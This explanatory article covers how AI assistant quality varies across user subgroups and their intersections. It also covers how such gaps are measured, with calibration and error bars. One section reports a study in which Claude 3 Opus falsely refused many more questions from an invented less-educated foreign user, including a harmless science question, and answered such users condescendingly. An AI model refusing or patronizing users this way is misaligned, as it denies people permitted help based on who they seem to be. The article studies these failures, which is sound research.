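# Guaranteeing consistent AI assistant quality across intersecting groups of users

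## What does consistent quality across user subgroups mean?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that uses a language model to answer open-ended requests. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, most commonly for practical guidance, writing and looking for information. These users include native and non-native speakers of every major language, and they vary widely in age and education. An assistant can do well on average and still serve some of them badly. Consistent quality across user subgroups means, roughly, that responses are about as good for each group of users as for users overall, including groups defined by a combination of traits.

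What counts as a good response depends on the request. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a set of usage statistics, sorts messages to ChatGPT into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants a piece of work, such as a draft or code) and expressing (the user shares a view or feeling and wants neither). Suppose several parents ask how much of a common painkiller a small child can safely take. One gets the wrong dose, which is a failure of correctness. Another gets the right dose but no warning that some cold remedies contain the same drug, so the response is incomplete. A third is only told to see a doctor, which is a false refusal if the question was safe to answer. A fourth gets everything needed, but in a tone that implies the parent is careless.

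Such differences can come from the request itself, since people ask about different things and word their requests differently. They can also come from an identity cue, which is any information the model has about the user, such as a stated trait, a dialect, earlier conversations or a name. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used this feature to replay the same requests under different names. One request asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can refer to a field of education or engineering. The mix of education and engineering answers shifted with the name, but this difference vanished when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A model can also respond differently when the same user repeats a request, so a single pair of responses proves very little, and researchers have to compare many.

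Some differences in responses are harmless or even welcome. A beginner may be glad of simpler words, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for tailoring some responses to who the user is. Responses can therefore differ and still be consistent in quality, but judging this requires a way to distinguish a response that suits the user from one that is worse, which is hard to do for tone.

Consistent quality across user subgroups concerns fairness to users, which is also separate from fairness to the people a text is about. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the person chatting "first-person fairness" and fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges "third-person" fairness. Most earlier research on fair algorithms concerned third-person fairness to people such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates, who never talk to the system. In the paper's example, Lakisha asks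 a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. If the chatbot writes a weaker letter because Lakisha is asking, she has received worse service, and Emily is harmed too. Writing weaker letters about people like Emily, no matter who asks, would be unfair to the people described.

The older work does not apply directly to AI assistants, because many of its definitions count decisions. Statistical parity, for instance, requires a system to approve the same share of each group. A reference letter is neither an approval nor a rejection, so someone has to turn it into a number before applying such a definition.

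### From a response to a quality score

The number is a quality score, and the grader is the person, answer key or other model that assigns it. The simplest score is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one. A group's accuracy is then the share of its responses that score 1. Refusals can be scored the same way, with 0 for a false refusal and 1 for a correct one.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science test from OpenAI, shows two ways to score an answer as 1 or 0. Its olympiad-style questions have short answers, such as a number, a formula or a brief phrase, which the grader compares with a key. Its research questions call for long, open-ended answers. For each research question, an expert wrote a 10-point rubric of separate items to check, such as whether the answer contains a certain equation. A model reads the answer and awards the points, and a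 total of seven or more counts as a success.

A pass mark like this can hide differences between groups because it counts all passing responses equally. If one group's responses always earned 7 points and another's always earned 10, both groups would have an accuracy of 100 percent. A tester who cares about differences above the pass mark has to keep the point scores.

Model graders also depend heavily on having something to grade against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had inexpensive models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. With the full rubric, reliability was 0.888, where 1 means perfect agreement. Removing the rubric's criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised the scores. This matters for assistants because many ordinary requests, such as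 writing a polite email to a landlord, have no official answer.

A grader's mistakes mainly add noise if they affect all groups equally. Mistakes that affect one group more are worse, because they can make the assistant's quality appear uneven when it isn't, or hide a real gap. One reason for concern is that when Eloundou and colleagues used a model to judge whether pairs of responses reinforced harmful stereotypes, its ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race.

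### Subgroups and how fast they multiply

A subgroup is a set of users or requests that share one or more traits, such as non-native speakers of English or medical questions from people over 70. An intersectional subgroup, such as non-native speakers without a degree, is defined by two or more traits together. Subgroups may overlap, and one person usually belongs to many.

Mathematicians describe a subgroup with a group function, a rule g that gives 1 for a case inside the subgroup and 0 for a case outside it. This makes intersections easy to write down. If g₁ is 1 for non-native speakers and g₂ is 1 for people without a degree, then the product g₁ × g₂ is 1 only for non-native speakers without a degree. With m(G) for the accuracy in subgroup G and m(all) for the accuracy over everyone, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write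 the usual definition of fairness as

|m(G) − m(all)| < ε for every subgroup G,

where ε is the largest gap that one is willing to tolerate.

Covering every subgroup is difficult because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of traits. Two yes/no traits divide users into four full intersections, or cells, and each further yes/no trait doubles the number, so n traits give 2ⁿ cells. Ten traits give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. If we also count subgroups that leave some traits open, like "non-native speakers, with or without a degree", each trait can be yes, no or ignored, which makes 3ⁿ subgroups, or 59,049 for ten traits. Himmelreich and colleagues work through a more realistic case for Europe, with three yes/no traits, one trait with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 cells,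 before including age.

No one can guarantee consistent quality for every conceivable subgroup. As Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, the people a system got wrong are themselves a subgroup, and its accuracy for them is zero by definition, so any imperfect system would fail. A workable guarantee has to specify a collection of subgroups that simple rules can describe, defined without reference to the system's mistakes.

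Given all this, it is tempting to check one trait at a time and hope that the combinations take care of themselves. A made-up example shows why that can fail. Suppose an assistant's users fall into four cells of equal size, with these accuracies:

| | Degree | No degree | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Non-native English | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

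Native speakers, non-native speakers, people with degrees and people without them all get acceptable responses 80 percent of the time. But the rate for each combination of language background and education is 10 points above or below 80, so the worst-served groups are 20 points below the best-served. A tester who checked each trait separately and allowed a gap of 5 points would miss this difference.

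Looking more carefully at the single-trait figures would not help. If the cells are equal in size and all four single-trait groups score 80, the two cells on one diagonal must score 80 + t and the two on the other 80 − t, for some number t. The single-trait figures are the same whatever t is. If t is 0, all four cells score 80, but if t is 20, half the users get 100 percent and the other half get 60.

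The example adapts one that Kearns and colleagues gave for race and gender. Their imagined system approves only Black men and white women, in a population where the four combinations are equally common. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of Black people and half of white people, but within any one combination it approves everybody or nobody. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", and they found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality and argued that courts miss discrimination against Black women when they treat race and sex as separate questions. In one case she discusses, a court saw no sex discrimination at General Motors because the company had hired women, all of them white, during years when it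 hired no Black women.

### Calibration

So far we have considered how often an assistant is right. A related question is whether anyone can tell how likely a particular response is to be right. A confidence score estimates that probability as a number between 0 and 1, and calibration is a basic test of such estimates.

The classic illustration of calibration is weather forecasting. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 60 percent of the days given a 60 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this as E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v the forecaster uses. Here p(x) is the forecast for day x, y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and E[y | p(x) = v] is the average of y over the days with forecast v. For an assistant, y is 1 if the response was correct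 and p(x) is its confidence score, so 80 percent of responses with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Calibrated forecasts are useful because people can act on them. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If that person has only calibrated forecasts to rely on, no rule does better than carrying the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10 percent.

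Calibration by itself is a weak property. Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, yet nobody would learn from those forecasts whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. Calibration also describes only averages over everyone. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for patients in general but very inaccurate for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to change the overall figure much.

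The four-cell example shows both weaknesses. Suppose the assistant gives every response a confidence score of 0.8. The scores are perfectly calibrated over all users, and also among native speakers, non-native speakers, people with degrees, and people without them. But in every cell they are off by 10 percentage points. Suppose a native speaker without a degree double-checks any answer with more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. This user trusts an answer scored 0.8 because the score implies a 20 percent chance of error, but the real chance is 30 percent. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are stronger conditions that require confidence scores to be accurate within each of a chosen collection of subgroups.

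### Sampling error

The accuracies in the example were given. In practice, a tester grades a limited number of responses, so the measured accuracy has sampling error, meaning that it depends partly on which requests happened to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the aim is to estimate accuracy over the whole pool. If each response is scored 0 or 1 and a share s of n responses is correct, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured share to 1.96 above it. If testers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true value.

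With 1,000 graded responses, 80 percent of them correct, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. That calculation assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions from the same user, or one question in ten languages, carry less information than ten unrelated ones. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

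What the tester wants to know also matters. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider universe are larger because they have to allow for the choice of questions. Users will mostly send requests that aren't on the list, so a promise to them about quality has to cover the wider universe.

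Splitting the data into subgroups makes the intervals even wider. If the 1,000 responses fall evenly into the four cells, each cell has 250, and a measured accuracy of 70 percent has an interval of about 64 to 76, which is narrow enough to show that the cell falls short of 80. With 40 cells, each has 25 responses, and the interval around an accuracy near 70 percent extends about 18 points either way, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. Ten yes/no traits produce 1,024 cells, more than the number of responses. Himmelreich and colleagues observe that the measured accuracy for a group of one is always 0 or 100 percent.

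## How much does assistant quality differ between groups of users?

Measured gaps in quality range from undetectable to more than 60 percentage points. Their size depends on the group, the model and how the user's identity is conveyed to the model. A user's name makes almost no difference. Non-native English lowers quality somewhat, dialects usually lower accuracy by a few points, and accuracy mostly disappears for speakers of a few small African languages. One experiment found a severe drop for users who were both foreign and poorly educated, but little or no drop for users with only one of those traits.

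Most of these studies simulate users because data on small subgroups is scarce. Researchers send the same list of questions once for each group, changing only the identity cue. No group gets harder questions than another, and even a rare combination of traits can have a thousand graded responses. But a "group" may consist of only one or a few invented people.

### Users with invented biographies

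In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model also answered every question without a biography, as a baseline. A response that picked none of the options counted as a refusal, which lowered accuracy as much as a wrong answer did.

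The main biographies crossed education with English proficiency. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD, and Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei comes from a Russian village with hardly any school and writes broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users, and for the non-native speakers, than with no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude and weaker for Llama 3, while GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who is both less educated and a non-native speaker.

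To study country of origin, the researchers adapted the web pages of real PhD students into six biographies, a man and a woman each from the United States, Iran and China. Country made essentially no difference for GPT-4 or Llama 3. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly with no biography, about 95 percent for the Americans and the Chinese, and 92.9 and 91.3 percent for the Iranian man and woman. With biographies of six less educated users from the same countries, Claude's science accuracy fell to about 92 percent for the Americans, 84 for the Chinese and 80 for the Iranians. GPT-4 also lost 2 to 3 points on science for all six.

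A further experiment isolated education more carefully. For each of two countries, the researchers wrote a pair of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, one with a high level of education and one with a low level. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
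|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

In the study, Claude got 19 out of 20 science questions right for an educated Iranian user but fewer than 14 out of 20 for a less educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences between users.

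Llama 3's results call for more caution. Every biography, including the well-educated American's, lowered the model's science accuracy by at least 11 points and raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA. Irrelevant text before a question may simply disrupt a small model's answers. Comparing a group with the no-biography baseline therefore mixes the effect of having any biography with the effect of that particular one, so it is safer to compare biographies with each other.

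Even that comparison has a problem, because scores depend on a biography's wording as well as the traits it describes. For highly educated Americans, Llama 3 got 89 to 90 percent of the science questions right with the biographies adapted from real students and 67 percent with the one in the table. For less educated Iranians, Claude scored about 80 percent with one set of biographies and 69 percent with another. Differences of 10 to 20 points between biographies of the same kind of person are as large as most of the gaps the study attributes to the traits.

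The refusals followed the same pattern as Claude's accuracy. Claude refused 3.61 percent of questions when given no biography and 10.9 percent when the biography described a less educated foreign user. It refused between 3.0 and 3.8 percent for educated Americans, less educated Americans and educated foreigners. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2 percent for any kind of user, and Llama 3 at most 2 percent. Claude had answered many of the same questions for other users, so most of the extra refusals look like false refusals. The topics included nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. When asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude told the Russian villager that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and offered to talk about fishing or folk music. Without a biography, it answered "nuclear" and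 explained why.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the responses in which the models had not picked an answer. They judged 43.74 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, against less than 1 percent for highly educated users. Some of the published examples are plainly patronizing, but others look more like confusion about who is speaking. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in simple English that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The model seems to have treated the user's biography as a role to play, an easy mistake when the prompt is a first-person introduction followed directly by a question. The response would still have served the user badly, but the cause may be the odd prompt more than a low opinion of the user.

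The researchers acknowledge that few people introduce themselves this way, and that invented biographies tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the results. They see the experiment as a warning about memory features, which can carry personal details into later chats. The AAAI conference published the paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in March 2026, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest follow-up is *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares stated identity with dialect. The 10.9 percent refusal rate is therefore good evidence that an assistant can fail in this way, but a poor guide to how often today's assistants do.

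### Non-native English

Many people never tell an assistant where they come from or how long they went to school, but everyone has to write a request, and a large number write it in a second language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the share of users in each country who mainly wrote to a chatbot in English with the share of the population who know English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, people used English with the chatbot more than the share of English speakers would suggest.

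Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how weaker English affects the quality of the responses such users get. They selected writing requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as drafting a message, summarizing an argument or editing a text. A language model then translated the Chinese requests into English of varying quality, following a rubric for grading English learners' essays. The rubric gives 1 to 4 points each for content, organization, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions of requests. The researchers sent a random sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and another model graded the responses from 1 to 5.

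Users with better English got better responses. Each additional point on one dimension of the rubric was associated with a response quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the effect is the same at every step, moving from the worst to the best level on one dimension would raise the score by 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. A user with weak English may therefore get responses similar in quality to those a fluent user would get from a noticeably smaller model.

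The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but they tended to mirror broader qualities of the request, such as poor organization and a narrow vocabulary. This is a particular disadvantage in writing tasks, where people may be using the assistant to make up for their limited English.

Part of the gap probably comes from missing information. "Content" was one of the two dimensions with the strongest effect, and requests at its lowest level are meant to contain vague or off-topic ideas, which give the model less to work with. The grader saw a good translation of the original, and so judged the response against an intention that may have been missing from the request the model received. The user still gets a worse response, but a fluent speaker who wrote an equally vague request presumably would too. The effect of mechanics, the other of the two dimensions, is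 clearer evidence of a penalty for imperfect English, because a misspelled request can still contain everything the model needs.

Zhou and colleagues checked how well the translations preserved the original meaning, and human readers rated a sample of 100 at 4.13 out of 5 on average. They also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still had a positive effect, organization had almost none, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. The overall finding held in this comparison, but the effects of individual dimensions are less certain.

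The grader is another weak point. On 100 responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human graders, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One model imitating Chinese speakers wrote all the imperfect English. The study also covers only the first response in a conversation, and a user who gets a poor one can ask again, though that takes time and effort.

### Dialects

Native speakers can also write in ways that differ from the standard English of most training data. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions of three tests in six varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern. One test was a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. The other two were SciQ and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from accounting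 to religion. Software changed the grammar of the questions by rule and left the answer options unchanged. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. The researchers tested three small models: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

They report the results in two ways. The plain comparison is between accuracy on the rewritten questions and accuracy on the standard ones. GPT-4o mini lost between 0.1 and 1.6 points on SciQ, between 0.5 and 3.1 on the Google questions, and between 1.7 and 6.1 on MMLU. Its losses for African American English were 0.7, 1.9 and 2.3 points, respectively. On most tests, accuracy fell most for Singaporean English, with Mistral 7B losing 5.6 points on the Google questions.

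The other comparison counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The losses are then much larger, up to 21.6 points, and the paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 20 percent. Pan and colleagues prefer this measure because it singles out questions that the model can answer. But it counts every answer that changes from right to wrong and ignores every answer that changes from wrong to right. The 21.6-point loss is for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. The model's accuracy on all questions there was 34.1 percent, the same as in standard English, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so many of the model's original right answers were probably lucky. Any rewording that made the model guess again would have produced a similar loss.

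The plain comparison is also imperfect, because the scores cover different sets of questions. The software could not change every question, since a rule about "you" applies only to sentences containing that word. Each dialect's score covers only the questions that changed, while the standard English score covers nearly all of them. For Chicano English, 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions changed, and these may have been harder even in standard English. GPT-4o mini's largest loss on MMLU in the plain comparison was for Chicano English, but by the other measure, which compares the two versions of each question, that loss was the smallest of the six dialects.

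These dialects probably lower small models' accuracy by a few points, with the loss concentrated in certain constructions. Three of them ("y'all", "it" used in place of "there", and leaving out forms of "to be") each accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss on the questions where they applied. The true loss could be higher, because Pan and colleagues cite other work in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on text converted to it by rules. It could also be lower for larger and newer models, which the study did not test.

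### Languages other than English

The gaps between languages are much wider, and results are available for models from 2026. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, made by more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries. One part has 103 four-option questions, which native speakers checked in 131 varieties. Another has 100 two-option questions per language that local researchers wrote from scratch, more than half of them about local foods, customs or other parts of the culture. The latest version covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and many open-weight models.

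The best models average more than 90 percent correct on both parts, but they score much lower in some languages. For the best proprietary model, accuracy on the translated questions differs by 68 points between its best and worst languages. The highest score by any model was 33 percent in Ekpeye, 37 percent in Idoma, 60 percent in Isoko and 66 percent in Urhobo, all Nigerian languages. With about 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for Ekpeye is roughly 24 to 42 percent, so the best models may do no better in Ekpeye than guessing, which would give 25 percent.

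Such extreme cases are rare. In all but six of the 131 varieties, at least one model reached 90 percent on the translated questions. Users of open-weight models face broader differences. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the test, averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in sub-Saharan African languages.

Models can score much lower on questions about local life than on translated questions, a gap that a translated test alone would miss. In Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, the best score was 92 percent on the translated questions and 72 percent on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, from Madagascar, the scores were 95 and 76 percent. This suggests that the models understand these languages fairly well but know less about the places where people speak them. The comparison is rough, since each language has its own local questions and some sets are harder than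 others. However, the local questions have only two options, so they are easier to guess, which should make the gap look smaller than it is.

These gaps between languages do not directly measure gaps between people, because someone who speaks Idoma can ask in English, as many people in that position do. They then get the quality the assistant offers for their English. Global PIQA shows how much worse the models perform when a person does not have that choice.

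### Users' names

All the evidence so far comes from test questions or artificially altered requests. The largest study of real user requests found almost no difference in quality, but it varied only the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million requests that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT, mostly in late 2023, and generated responses under names typical of men and women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. GPT-4o graded responses from GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. No comparison by gender or race showed a statistically significant difference.

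The researchers also looked for harmful stereotyping, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because responses vary at random, the reverse can also happen, so they subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. For gender, this net rate was below 0.1 percent on randomly chosen requests for every model they tested. The net rate was higher when the model had more freedom. On requests to write a story, it exceeded 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and stayed below 1 percent for the newer models.

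This is reassuring about names, and using real requests is a considerable strength. But the study changes only the name and keeps the request the same, so it cannot detect harm that comes from how people write or what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues as evidence of what their method leaves out. All the requests were in English. The grader was a model from the same company, and for most everyday requests it had no official answer to grade against. Averaging over random requests could also hide a gap in a few kinds of request.

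The study is also hard to compare with the one on biographies because their set-ups differ. ChatGPT can learn a name through its Memory feature or through Custom Instructions, a profile that the user fills in. With Custom Instructions, the model also receives a hidden message saying that the profile is "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should mention the profile only when a request directly concerns it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave their models no such instruction. Rates of harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT were about twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions.

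### How much depends on the identity cue

One study found large gaps when biographies indicated users' groups, and another found none when names did. The studies also used different models, traits and questions. Researchers need to keep these and everything else the same to find out how much the choice between a biography and a name matters.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of indicating a user's gender, age, and race or ethnicity to a model. Four of them gave the user's name or stated the trait outright ("I am a woman"), either in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model, or in the user's own message. The other two supplied earlier conversations, either real ones from people with the trait or imitations written by a model. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1,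 Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, produced about 10.5 million responses to questions on health, law, salaries, government benefits, politics and personal conflicts.

Eight tasks and three traits gave 24 combinations in which to look for a difference between groups. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24 combinations, and a trait stated by the user produced significant differences in 20. Real earlier conversations, which the researchers consider the most natural cue, produced significant differences in 9. In 7 of those 9 cases, no other cue led to exactly the same conclusion about which groups differed.

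This mostly reconciles the earlier results. OpenAI's study used a name supplied by the system, the kind of cue that had the least effect here. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a self-description placed directly before the question, which resembles the cue that had the most effect. A model may treat such a statement as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, even when the trait is irrelevant to the question. Real use probably falls in between, since people do mention facts about themselves, but seldom right before a science question.

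The number of significant differences doesn't show how large they are, because with millions of responses even a small gap can be statistically significant. The clearest figures for quality come from the two tasks with an answer key: judging whether a medical claim was true, and judging whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong. On both, accuracy could be more than 5 points lower for non-binary users than for men, mostly when the trait was explicit. The answer key for the Reddit task is the majority view of Reddit users, so accuracy on that task measures agreement with that majority.

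Changing the cue that signals a user's race or gender can reverse a gap. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for advice on health, salaries and legal rights. One of the models was GPT-5.2, which is far more recent than those in most such studies. The prompts signaled race or gender through a name, an explicit statement or earlier conversations, and they also signaled race through dialect. The right answer never depended on either trait. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored White users, both by statistically significant margins. Gender cues also conflicted in this way in 8 of the 9 combinations. If the direction shown by most cues is correct, a tester who used a single cue would get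 the direction wrong 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

The reason is that the cue affected responses more than the group did. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted a model's responses from those it gave with no cue. These shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of cue. Weeber and colleagues report higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they compared the responses themselves, which depend mostly on the question and so would be similar under almost any cue.

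A cue can also change a model's answers without telling it anything about the user's identity. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognized nearly all Black users from an explicit statement but fewer than 10 percent from dialect. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified a Black user from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than the other models' advice, so it was reacting to the wording alone. The result is the same for people who write in that dialect, but the cause matters for finding or fixing the problem, because removing every mention of race from the prompt would do nothing.

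These experiments are also limited, because Tonneau and colleagues allowed only a yes, a no or a number as an answer, and most of the questions in both studies have no answer key. If a model more often tells one group to see a doctor, it is inconsistent, but the figures don't show which group got the better advice. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that responses from Llama 3 and Qwen3 varied with the user's identity in every application it examined, from medical advice to eligibility for government benefits.

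The objection applies more strongly to claims about education, nationality, race or gender, which assume that a name or a biography represents a whole group. A gap found with a single cue is weak support for those claims. Studies of non-native English, dialects and other languages don't need that assumption, because they test the effect of the user's writing itself. The gaps they find can still be unrealistic if the writing is artificial, as in FABLE.

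### Users with several traits

Very little of this evidence concerns intersections. The studies of non-native English, dialects and languages vary only how the user writes, and don't report whether the effect differs for, say, older people or people without a degree. Weeber and colleagues gave each simulated user a single trait because testing all the combinations would have taken too much computation. Eloundou and colleagues did compare men and women within each racial group, but for stereotypes rather than accuracy. They found that harmful gender stereotypes were most common for White-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones.

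The results also depend on what counts as an intersectional effect. Suppose accuracy is 3 points lower for non-native speakers, 4 points lower for people without a degree, and 7 points lower for people with both traits. The last group fares worst, but the single-trait gaps already predict its result. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) calls such effects additive and separates them from true interactions, in which the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Many audits report a combination whenever people with both traits fare worse than people with either trait alone. Additive effects pass that test, so it overstates how often traits interact. It can also miss real interactions when one trait raises accuracy and the other lowers it.

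The matched biographies of Poole-Dayan and colleagues make it possible to test whether the effects of education and nationality simply add up. Claude's science accuracy was 94.1 percent for the educated American, 0.7 points higher for the educated Iranian, and 2.4 points lower for the less educated American. Adding these effects predicts 92.4 percent for the less educated Iranian, but the actual figure was 69.3 percent, 23 points lower. Claude also refused this user 10.9 percent of the time, while the single traits predict about 3.5 percent. Almost all of the harm came from the combination, so a tester who studied education only among Americans, or nationality only among the educated, would have found almost none of it.

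Llama 3's science scores resemble the made-up example of four cells in which every single-trait average was the same. Averaged over education, its accuracy was 70.9 percent for Americans and 71.5 for Iranians. Averaged over country, it was 72.2 percent for high education and 70.2 for low. Both gaps are small, yet accuracy for the four combinations ranged from 66 to 77 percent, and it was almost as low for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Each combination was tested with only one biography, and wording alone could change Llama 3's accuracy by 20 points, so the differences may reflect the four texts more than the four kinds of people. Still, the scores show that large differences between combinations can occur alongside similar single-trait averages in real measurements of a language model.

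Some recent studies test a broader range of combinations. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) crossed four traits to create 81 user profiles, but it tested the models on emotional intelligence, where the right answer is harder to establish than in a science exam. *LLM GerryMandering* looked for interactions in all 738 pairs of identities for which it had at least 50 simulated people. Testing pairs still misses problems that arise only when three traits combine. Among the studies of factual accuracy described here, only Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study crossed as many as three traits, using twelve biographies that combined country, education and gender.

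## What could a provider promise to every subgroup?

A provider could respond to such gaps with a public promise, but "equally good for everyone" can mean several things. The provider could promise that all subgroups get equal quality, that each gets a minimum quality, or that none gets worse responses than necessary. It could also promise that quality stays the same when only the user's identity changes, or that the assistant's confidence scores match its accuracy for every subgroup. A formula can express each promise, but a provider can keep any one of them and still disappoint its users.

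### Equal quality

The most direct promise is that any two subgroups G and G′ get nearly the same quality:

|m(G) − m(G′)| ≤ ε.

As before, ε is the tolerance, but m(G) is now the average quality score in subgroup G. Accuracy is the simplest such score. The promise covers every pair of subgroups in a collection that the provider names in advance. This is stricter than comparing each subgroup with users overall, because two subgroups can each be within 5 points of the overall average and still be 10 points apart.

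Suppose an assistant gives acceptable responses to 92 percent of requests from native English speakers and 80 percent of those from non-native speakers, and the provider has promised a gap of at most 5 points. The provider could keep the promise by moving native speakers to a cheaper model that scores 85 percent, without improving responses for anyone. An update that raised the rates to 96 percent for native speakers and 88 percent for non-native speakers would help both groups but still break the promise, because the gap would be 8 points.

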